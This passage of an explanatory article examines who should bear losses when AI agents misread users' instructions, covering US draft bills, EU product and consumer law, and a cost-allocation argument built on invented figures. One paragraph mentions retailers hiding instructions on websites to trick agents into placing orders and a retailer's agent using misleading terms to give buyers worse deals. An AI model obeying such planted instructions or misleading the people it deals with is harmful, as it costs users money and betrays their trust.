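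The draft SAFE AI Act has broader liability terms, but they probably wouldn't help the buyer of the shirt. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a law for the most advanced models, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An agent's user is not normally a third party to its actions. If an agent told to cancel its user's order cancelled a stranger's instead, the stranger would have a better claim under this wording than the user. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

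Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also focuses on third parties. It would make it easier for them to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). None of these proposals gives users a simple right to a refund when an agent misreads their instructions.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

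The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a user charged for an unwanted shirt has no claim under it, even if the agent was defective. The same would be true of the $10,000 currency bet. But if an agent misread "clean up my photos" and permanently deleted a family's collection, the family could claim for the lost data, provided a court found the agent defective.

Consumer law helps more with the shirt. EU buyers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so the right also covers an agent's mistaken purchase, although the buyer may have to pay for the return. It doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, so the family would still bear most of the cost of Wagman's misread vacation.

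The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Agents have since prompted renewed calls for legislation.

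### Who should bear the loss

The argument for making users pay is that they choose to delegate, benefit from the convenience, decide how to word the request and can set spending limits. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to be careful, and some might blame the agent for purchases they regretted. This argument is reasonable for a request such as "book a good hotel in New York", which Davis Wright Tremaine uses as an example of an instruction that could lead to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. It is weak when the user said "do not buy it", because the user could have done little more to prevent the purchase.

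The provider controls the model, how it translates a request into a mandate, and whether it asks or acts. Wagman suggests placing losses on whichever party can prevent them at the lowest cost. In an invented example, 10,000 shopping tasks lead to 50 unwanted purchases that each cost $20 to correct, or $1,000 in total. The other figures below are also invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
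|---|---|---|---|
| Users check every task closely | $5,000 | $900 | −$4,100 |
| The provider asks before doubtful purchases | $200 | $700 | $500 |
| Retailers verify every mandate | $400 | $300 | −$100 |

With these figures, the provider should take the precaution. Making it pay for mistakes would give it a reason to do so and would bring its threshold for acting without asking closer to the one users would choose.

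Provider liability would also spread the loss more evenly. Suppose an agent makes an unwanted purchase in 1% of tasks for most users, but in 4% for the tenth of users whose requests it understands worst, and each such purchase loses $20. If users bear the loss, it averages 20 cents per task for most of them and 80 cents for the worst-understood tenth. If the provider bears it and raises prices equally to cover it, everyone pays 26 cents more per task.

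This rule might raise prices, expose small providers to losses they can't cover, and lead providers to demand so many approvals that their agents stop being useful. Several companies may also share the blame. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behavior, which makes causation hard to establish, and it recommends distributing liability along this supply chain. Users would find it simpler to claim from one company, usually the provider, which could then recover part of the cost from the others.

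Retailers have the least to do with most misreadings because they never receive the user's original words. Making them pay would encourage generous returns and careful checks, but it would also charge them for mistakes they couldn't detect. The case for liability is much stronger if a retailer ignores a mandate that forbids buying, or hides instructions on its website that trick the agent into placing an order. A retailer should also bear the loss if its own agent uses misleading terms to give the buyer a worse deal.

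Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment standards will settle liability themselves, because each would prefer that another bear the loss. But her own example shows that private rules can sometimes work. When the card industry introduced chips, it made whichever party had not adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. Card networks could similarly charge the loss to a provider that didn't supply a mandate or a retailer that didn't check it. A misreading is harder to establish than a missing chip reader, though, because someone has to compare the mandate with the user's original request, and the provider may have the only record of that request.
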